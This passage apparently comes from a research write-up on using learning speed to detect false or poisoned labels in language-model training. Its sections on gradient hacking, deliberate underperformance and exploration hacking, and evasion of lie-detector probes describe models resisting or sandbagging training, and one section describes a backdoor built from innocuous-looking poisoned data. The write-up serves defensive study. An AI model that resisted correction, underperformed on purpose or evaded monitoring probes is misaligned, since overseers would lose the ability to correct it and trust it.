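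*P2P* (2025) describes a defence that doesn't require developers to find the poisoned examples. They plant harmless triggers of their own, with alternative labels, to steer the model's predictions away from those the attacker intended. Because the defence targets hidden triggers, it seems unlikely to correct a false claim that the model makes in answer to an ordinary question.

### When clean data makes poison work

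Judging examples or batches of labels in isolation can also miss effects that appear only when they are combined with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

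They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so training can attribute the German influence to either one, and it favours the task. Ordinary lists show that the task alone doesn't come with German, which leaves the name. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that passes to the name is

share = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

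Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. If q = 1, and a and c take the illustrative values 50 and 1,500, the share rises from 0.03 with no clean examples to 0.76 with 100,000. The equation doesn't explain every result, because a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean ones.

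The number lists don't contradict anything the model believes, so learning speed can't reveal a conflict. The effect also appeared with false labels. Clarke and colleagues put a patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". A network trained on these and on correctly labelled examples of other digits classified 9.8% of patched images of those other digits as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that rose to 60.5%.

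Developers who test one overseer's labels in a separate run could therefore find nothing wrong, even if those labels create a backdoor when combined with honest labels from others. Loss trajectories should come from a run on the full mixture of labels.

### Could a model resist a label?

The model itself might also manipulate the signal. *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) considers a trained model that pursues its own objective and behaves well during training only to protect that objective. Such a model might act so that gradient descent changes it in the way it prefers. In Hubinger's example, the model checks whether its objective is intact and fails badly if it isn't. Any change to the objective would then raise the loss, so training would preserve the objective.

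A model that could control how quickly it learned a label might keep the loss high on a correction that conflicted with its objective, or fit a false label quickly so that nobody rechecked it. It would need to recognise that it was in training, work out how the label threatened its objective, and influence its own gradient through its activations. The mechanism for doing this would also have to survive training.

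The last requirement is the hardest to meet because gradient descent changes every weight that contributes to the loss, including those of the resisting mechanism. Suppose the log-odds of a label are b − r, where b reflects the model's ordinary belief and r is the resistance. If b is −1 and r is 4, the log-odds are −5 and the label's probability is 0.007. The gradient is −0.993 for b and +0.993 for r, so each step raises b and lowers r by the same amount. In the two-answer equation used earlier, the model comes to favour the label after 3.0 units of time. It would take 1.6 units without resistance, and 6.0 to overcome an ordinary belief that started at the same probability.

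A mechanism could last longer if its weights had almost no gradient, or if the training code capped large gradients. But the model could still learn the label through other weights, and developers can log how often the cap applies.

Hubinger's example has a related problem. A sharp check has no effect on the gradient while the model passes it, so it can't steer training away from failure. Once the model fails, training can remove the check. Hubinger no longer endorses the example, according to *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022). Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to build a gradient hacker by hand. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) summarises their discussion, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none could exist.

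More recent evidence comes from attempts to make models hard to modify. One method, TAR, directly optimises a model's weights so that later fine-tuning won't remove its safety training, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning can consistently undo this protection. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) argues that a model resisting its own training has fewer options than developers who control the whole process, so current models would probably struggle to resist supervised fine-tuning. Better methods for making models resistant could weaken this argument. Even temporary resistance could distort a model's learning times, since a delay of a few hundred steps could be enough.

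Nobody has shown a model doing this spontaneously in supervised training. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) speculates that Anthropic's model strengthened its own good values during training, but this is an interpretation of the model's unusual behaviour and has not been tested by an experiment on its gradients.

### Strategic resistance and slow learning

Models have more influence over training in reinforcement learning, where they generate the answers that are rewarded. A model that never tries a good answer can't be rewarded for it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to deliberately underperform on certain biosecurity and AI research tasks. These models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore the abilities, while still performing well on related tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers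 quickly restored the abilities, which supports the view that fixed labels are much harder to resist.

The researchers had trained this resistance into the models. They also found that frontier models that had enough information about their training sometimes reasoned about suppressing their exploration. That is weaker evidence than a model successfully resisting.

A model can learn a label slowly without deliberately resisting training, because other training examples may oppose the label or the label may be unfamiliar. To suspect resistance, developers would need evidence that ordinary explanations don't predict. For example, the model might learn the same label more slowly only when the prompt indicates that training will change its goals. Even then, developers would need a control prompt of similar length and style, since wording alone can alter the gradient.

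### Acting on the detector's verdict

Developers may let a detector change the training by removing suspect labels, giving them less weight or training against them. The detector's mistakes then affect what the model learns. Suppose the correct answer is "Volvo" but the model favours "BMW", and the detector flags an honest overseer's "Volvo" label. Removing the label leaves the false belief in place, and training against the label strengthens that belief, so the same correction would look even more suspicious in the next round.

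Li and colleagues found that isolating more images made their network unlearn backdoors more thoroughly but lowered its accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues limit this loss of accuracy by training against an isolated image only while the network still predicts the image's suspect label.

Filtering also changes which false labels remain. Suppose the model learns 80 of 100 false labels slowly and the other 20 at an ordinary speed. A filter that catches 90% of the slow ones leaves 8 of them and all 20 of the others. The share of false labels that the filter can't detect has risen from 20% to 71%, so its success in the first round is a poor predictor of its success in the second. Overseers may also adapt. If developers pay only for labels that pass the filter, even an honest overseer has a reason to give the answer the model already favours.

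The model can also change in response to the detector. If developers penalise conflicts between the model's answers and a probe's reading, training can reduce the penalty by making the answers honest or by altering the activations so that the probe no longer works. Research from 2025 found that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the training setup.

Recording learning speed without using it in the loss avoids this direct pressure. But developers who compare several runs and keep the one with the fewest flags would still select against the signal, because a higher learning rate can make a model fit both true and false labels before the detector can distinguish them.

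## From a slowly learned example to a judgement about its label

Measuring learning times gives developers a list of labels that the model learned slowly. Before they change any label, they need to know why the model learned it slowly. Contradicting what the model believes is only one possible reason, and a label that does so may correct a mistaken belief.

### Six causes of slow learning

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
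|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Ask the model the question in several wordings before training | It gives the same rival answer nearly every time |
| Novelty | Ask the model the question in several wordings before training | Its answers vary, and none has much probability |
| Difficulty | Let the model reason at length, or ask a stronger model | It now reaches the labelled answer |
| Ambiguity | Ask several people and have them explain their answers | They disagree for valid reasons |
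| Rarity | Add correctly labelled examples on the same subject and train again | The model learns the label sooner |
| Odd format | Rewrite the label in the form the model normally uses | Its probability before training rises sharply |

If a question has only two possible answers, developers can also train another copy of the model with the opposite label on that question. If the model is slow to learn either label, the cause is probably the question itself. If it learns the opposite label almost at once, the original label conflicts with the model's belief or with the other training labels, and the probability the model gave the original label before training helps show which. A label can also be slow to learn for more than one reason. For example, a model may confidently give the wrong answer to a hard sum, so it learns the correct label slowly both because the sum is hard and because the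 label contradicts its belief.

A learning-speed score doesn't show why an example was learned slowly, so developers need further checks to judge its label. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) tested 13 scores on eight kinds of hard example, including mislabelled images, images from an unrelated dataset and valid images with unusual framing. They warn that the scores can't be used to identify which kind a dataset contains. The distinction matters because developers may want to remove an unrelated image but collect more examples like a rare, valid one.

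How often a model's predictions match an example's label during training might help to distinguish difficult examples from mislabelled ones. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, the network's predictions for hard but correctly labelled images sometimes matched the label, while its predictions for mislabelled images persistently disagreed with it. However, if a language model firmly holds a false belief, its predictions might also persistently disagree with a correct label.

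Ambiguity is harder to detect from training behaviour. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared human disagreement with the behaviour of 29 models on SNLI and MNLI. How late in training the models settled on the majority answer correlated with human disagreement at only 0.37 to 0.44 on SNLI and 0.11 to 0.18 on MNLI, so developers who suspect a question is ambiguous still have to ask people.

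*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for rarity that artificially creates more training data. The extra examples should make a rare case look more trustworthy, but they don't help when a question has no single answer.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector flags 80% of the labels that contradict the model's beliefs and 5% of the others. A contradicted label is then 16 times as likely to get a flag. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds that a label is contradicted:

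odds after a flag = odds before × (80% / 5%)

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all labels that are contradicted. For 10,000 labels:

| | 2% contradicted | 0.2% contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted labels | 200 | 20 |
| Contradicted labels flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Other labels flagged | 490 | 499 |
| All flags | 650 | 515 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 3% |

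If half the labels were contradicted, 94% of the flags would be right. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained their error classifier on such a set, with equal numbers of flipped and untouched items. The share of correct flags on a balanced set is a poor guide to the share in ordinary data.

Flags can save reviewers time even when only 3% of them are right. Checking the 515 flagged labels would find 16 that contradict what the model believes, while checking 515 random labels would find about one. But automatically deleting the flagged labels would also remove 499 that don't contradict what the model believes.

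The false alarm rate is an average over different kinds of label, so checking for another cause of slow learning can remove many false alarms. In the 2% case, suppose that 400 of the 490 false alarms are novel labels, and that developers can recognise them because the model favoured no answer before training. Setting these aside leaves 160 contradicted labels among 250 flags, or 64%.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how often flags were right on ten well-known datasets. They flagged labels using a classifier's predictions, not its learning speed, and showed the flagged items to five reviewers each. (In the two largest datasets, they checked only a sample.) They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three reviewers supported it. On average, 51% of the flags were right, but the share varied widely:

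| Dataset | Flags checked | Labels judged wrong | Share of flags that were right | Confirmed errors as a share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |

In the three image datasets, flags were right more often where label errors were more common. The newsgroup posts show that other factors also affect how often flags are right. One falsely flagged image was correctly labelled as an aeroplane, but it was taken from the cockpit, a rare view that showed only part of the nose.

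### Whether the overseer or the model is wrong

Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022. Suppose a model's pretraining text ends shortly before the second change, and the model favours "Nur-Sultan". An overseer who supplies the label "Astana" in 2023 is right, and the model is out of date. If a newer model favours "Astana" and an overseer working from a 2020 atlas supplies the label "Nur-Sultan", the overseer is wrong. The loss trajectories will be the same in the two cases if the starting probabilities and the influence of the other examples are the same.

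A flag shows that the model and the label disagree, but not which is wrong. Rephrasing the question doesn't help, because a model with an outdated belief may give the same answer every time. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) similarly points out that low confidence in a label may come from the model's own limitations, so developers should combine confidence-based detectors with other methods.

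If developers know how reliable the overseer and the model are on similar questions, they can estimate which is right. Let a be the overseer's accuracy and b the model's. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, then

chance that the overseer is right = a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

If the overseer is right 95% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time, about 83% of the labels that contradict the model's beliefs are correct. In the example with 650 flags, about 132 of the 160 contradicted labels would then be corrections of the model, and only 28 would be overseer errors, or about 4% of all flags. If the two accuracies were swapped, 132 of the 160 would be overseer errors.

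The accuracies have to come from the same kind of question as the example being judged. A model that is right about 95% of capitals may be wrong about every capital that changed its name after the model's pretraining cutoff.

### Random errors, patterned errors and trusted labels

George and colleagues' survey describes most detectors as combinations of four parts:

1. A base model, which learns from the labels.
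2. A measurement on the trained model, such as the loss or the margin. (They call this a "probe", which is a broader use of the word than the one in earlier sections.)
3. An ensemble strategy, which provides several versions of the model to measure.
4. An aggregation method, which turns the measurements into one score.

The area under the margin, for example, uses a neural network as the base model, the margin as the measurement, successive stages of one training run as the versions, and a sum as the aggregation method. Learning time could use the same network and stages with a different measurement and aggregation method.

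George and colleagues then tested a range of detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets with two kinds of label error. They created random errors by giving each label a 30% chance of being redrawn at random from all the classes. They created errors that depend on the input by using labels from imperfect hand-written rules. For instance, a rule that marks every message containing "prize" as spam would mislabel every legitimate message containing that word.

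Removing suspicious labels worked less well for rule-based errors than for random flips. Results on the two kinds of error were also not clearly correlated, so a detector's success with random flips is a poor guide to how well it will handle an overseer's habitual errors. Seedat and colleagues also found errors that depend on the input harder to detect than uniformly random ones.

Filtering usually helped when George and colleagues used trusted labels to choose the settings, including how many examples to remove. When they used labels with the same kind of errors as the training set, filtering did no better than training on everything, and the chosen setting was often to remove nothing. A model that reproduces a rule's mistakes does well on a test set that contains the same mistakes.

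This led them to question the whole approach and ask why developers who have trusted labels should use them only to choose a threshold instead of training on them directly. They point to biquality learning, which trains on trusted and untrusted labels together and can weight each untrusted label differently.

That objection is strong if the trusted labels are plentiful and cover the same subjects as the overseer's, but weaker if developers can verify only a few hundred answers. A model would learn little about 10,000 unrelated facts from those answers, but developers could use them to estimate how often the overseer is wrong and to check whether the detector works. Developers can't use the same trusted labels for both training and a fair test. The benchmark's main experiments used linear models and decision trees, so its results may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

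### Is the probability before training enough?

Measuring a label's probability before training takes much less computation than measuring its learning time. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a full training step, so measuring every label's probability once takes about a third as much as an epoch of training. Measuring it 39 times for every label, as Steele did for a small part of the data, would take 39 times as much, not counting the training itself.

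If the model learned each label in isolation, the extra loss readings would add little to the starting probability, because in the two-answer equation used earlier that probability determines the learning time, apart from differences in how sensitive the network is to each question. Most of the additional information in a loss trajectory comes from the other examples, so the trajectory mainly helps to find labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the training set.

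The starting probability is also more useful than learning speed for detecting wrong labels that follow a rule, which is where learning speed is weakest. A model may learn these labels quickly, but it should still give them low probabilities before training, unless it already makes the same mistake or can predict it.

None of the experiments discussed here directly tested whether learning speed finds more false labels than the starting probability alone. Clemente and colleagues came close with their classifier of familiar, novel and contradicting facts, but they didn't compare it with learning times.

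Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, showed that measuring each label's loss just once can reveal many label errors. They fine-tuned a language model on one part of a dataset, then ranked the labels in another part by their loss. In a set of tweets where 5% of the part-of-speech labels were wrong, the 5% of labels with the highest loss included 65% of the errors, and the top 10% included 88%.

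Confident Learning is a more complex method that adjusts the model's predictions for each class. On film reviews, it had an average precision of 0.24 with an older, weaker model, compared with 0.58 for the simple ranking. (Average precision is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged as a reviewer works down the list.) Most of that gap probably came from the stronger model, because adding Confident Learning to the language models made almost no difference on the tweets. Across 13 language models, those that were better at the task were also better at finding errors.

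Chong and colleagues measured the label's probability after fine-tuning, when the model had already learned the task and the answer format. This avoids some false alarms from odd formats, but the model may also have learned the overseer's habits. They didn't test the probability before fine-tuning or the full loss trajectory.

Developers could test the value of learning speed on labels they know to be false. They would first predict each label's learning time from its starting probability, then check whether the false labels took longer than predicted. If the false labels didn't take longer, there would be little reason to take the extra readings.

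### A review procedure

Before training, developers can record the probability the model gives each label and its answers to several wordings of the question. They should also have people check a random sample of labels. This gives an estimate of the base rate of errors, and the sample can include errors that the model shares or learns quickly. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of labels are wrong, 1,000 random labels will contain about 20 errors, but at 0.2% they will contain only about two.

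#### Planting false labels

To calibrate the detector, developers can plant false labels in a copy of the training set and train a separate model on it. They should choose questions that the model answers correctly and consistently, so that the planted labels contradict its beliefs. If the detector catches 160 of 200 planted labels, its true catch rate on similar labels is probably between 74 and 86%. Developers can then set the threshold based on how many flags reviewers have time to check.

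The planted labels need to resemble real mistakes. Like the area-under-the-margin method, *DynClean* (2025) gives its planted examples a label for a class that doesn't exist. George and colleagues point out that this approach assumes planted errors behave like real ones. In Chong and colleagues' experiments, randomly flipped labels had high, distinctive losses, while the losses on human errors overlapped much more with those on correct labels. A detector calibrated on random flips would therefore miss more real errors than expected.

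Chong and colleagues obtained more realistic errors from datasets in which several people had labelled each item. They replaced final labels with one annotator's answer where it differed, or with a crowd's majority answer where experts disagreed with it. The first method probably best imitates an overseer with consistent habits. The crowd's mistakes were the hardest to find. Average precision was 0.48 when they affected 20% of the tweet labels, compared with 0.66 when other errors affected 5% of the labels. A random ranking would score about 0.20 and 0.05 respectively, so the detector improved on chance much less for the crowd's mistakes.

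#### Repeating the run

One training run is not enough to rank individual labels reliably. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand et al., 2024) reports training the same image network 40 times on CIFAR-10. Scores such as loss, learning time and forgetting varied considerably between runs, generally more for harder examples. Even when scores were averaged over five runs, 5 to 20% of the examples moved to the other half of the ranking when five different runs were used.

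Developers should therefore average over several runs, with the examples reordered each time. This also helps average out the effect of when each example appears in training, which Howard and Whitaker observed. Seedat and colleagues found that scores based on the model's outputs were among the most stable between runs.

#### Adding a second signal

If another detector also flagged 80% of contradicted labels and 5% of the others, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, the likelihood ratio for both flags together would be 16 × 16 = 256. With a base rate of 2%, 84% of the labels with both flags would be contradicted. But only 64% of the contradicted labels would get both flags.

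Two scores from the same training run are unlikely to be independent. Kwok and colleagues found that a single underlying measure of difficulty accounted for most of the variation in the scores they tested. Mickus and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.9 between scores that compare a model's predictions with the label. Learning time and the area under the margin should therefore not count as separate pieces of evidence.

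A different model provides a better second check on the label. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) describes methods that use several models with different architectures and flag a label when most of them predict a different one. But language models often learn from much of the same text, so they may share an outdated belief about Kazakhstan's capital. For factual questions, a reliable document with a known date is a more independent check than another model.

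#### Human review

Reviewers should see the overseer's answer and the model's answer in random order, without knowing which is which. They should also be able to say that both or neither is right, as Northcutt and colleagues' reviewers could. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels judged wrong in that study, 1,428 had a clear replacement. In 597 cases both labels applied, in 293 neither did, and in 598 the reviewers reached no majority.

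More careful review can lower the share of flags judged correct. Chong and colleagues repeated part of Northcutt and colleagues' review with added safeguards, because some reviewers had spent very little time on the text. The share of flags judged correct fell from 55% to 41% for film reviews and from 73% to 51% for Amazon product reviews. The average of 51% across the ten datasets may therefore be too high.

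Asking for reasons helps to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and explain each label. Two months later, the annotators judged whether each label and its explanation were valid, without knowing whose answers they were judging (*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, 2026). They made 7,732 judgements in total. GPT-4 found the errors better than the other automated methods did, but not as well as people.

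The action then depends on what the reviewers find:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The overseer is right | Keep the label, since it corrects the model |
| The overseer is wrong and the correct answer is clear | Replace the label |
| More than one answer is valid | Keep all the valid answers, or rewrite the question |
| Nobody can settle the answer | Drop the label, or send it to an expert |
| Several confirmed errors share a subject or an overseer | Escalate, and check the unflagged labels from the same source |

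Dropping labels has a downside even when there are plenty of others. In George and colleagues' benchmark, detectors usually removed a larger share of examples from the less common classes, where the remaining examples are most valuable. If the answer is uncertain but the question is useful, developers can keep the question, discard only its label, and use a training method that also learns from unlabelled examples.

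Escalation matters most when the errors follow a rule. If reviewers find that an overseer mislabelled three long questions, they would need to check the other long questions too, even if the model learned their labels quickly. Several similar errors could come from an honest misunderstanding or deliberate falsification, and the labels alone may not show which. Developers would need to look at the overseer's instructions, sources and incentives to find out.
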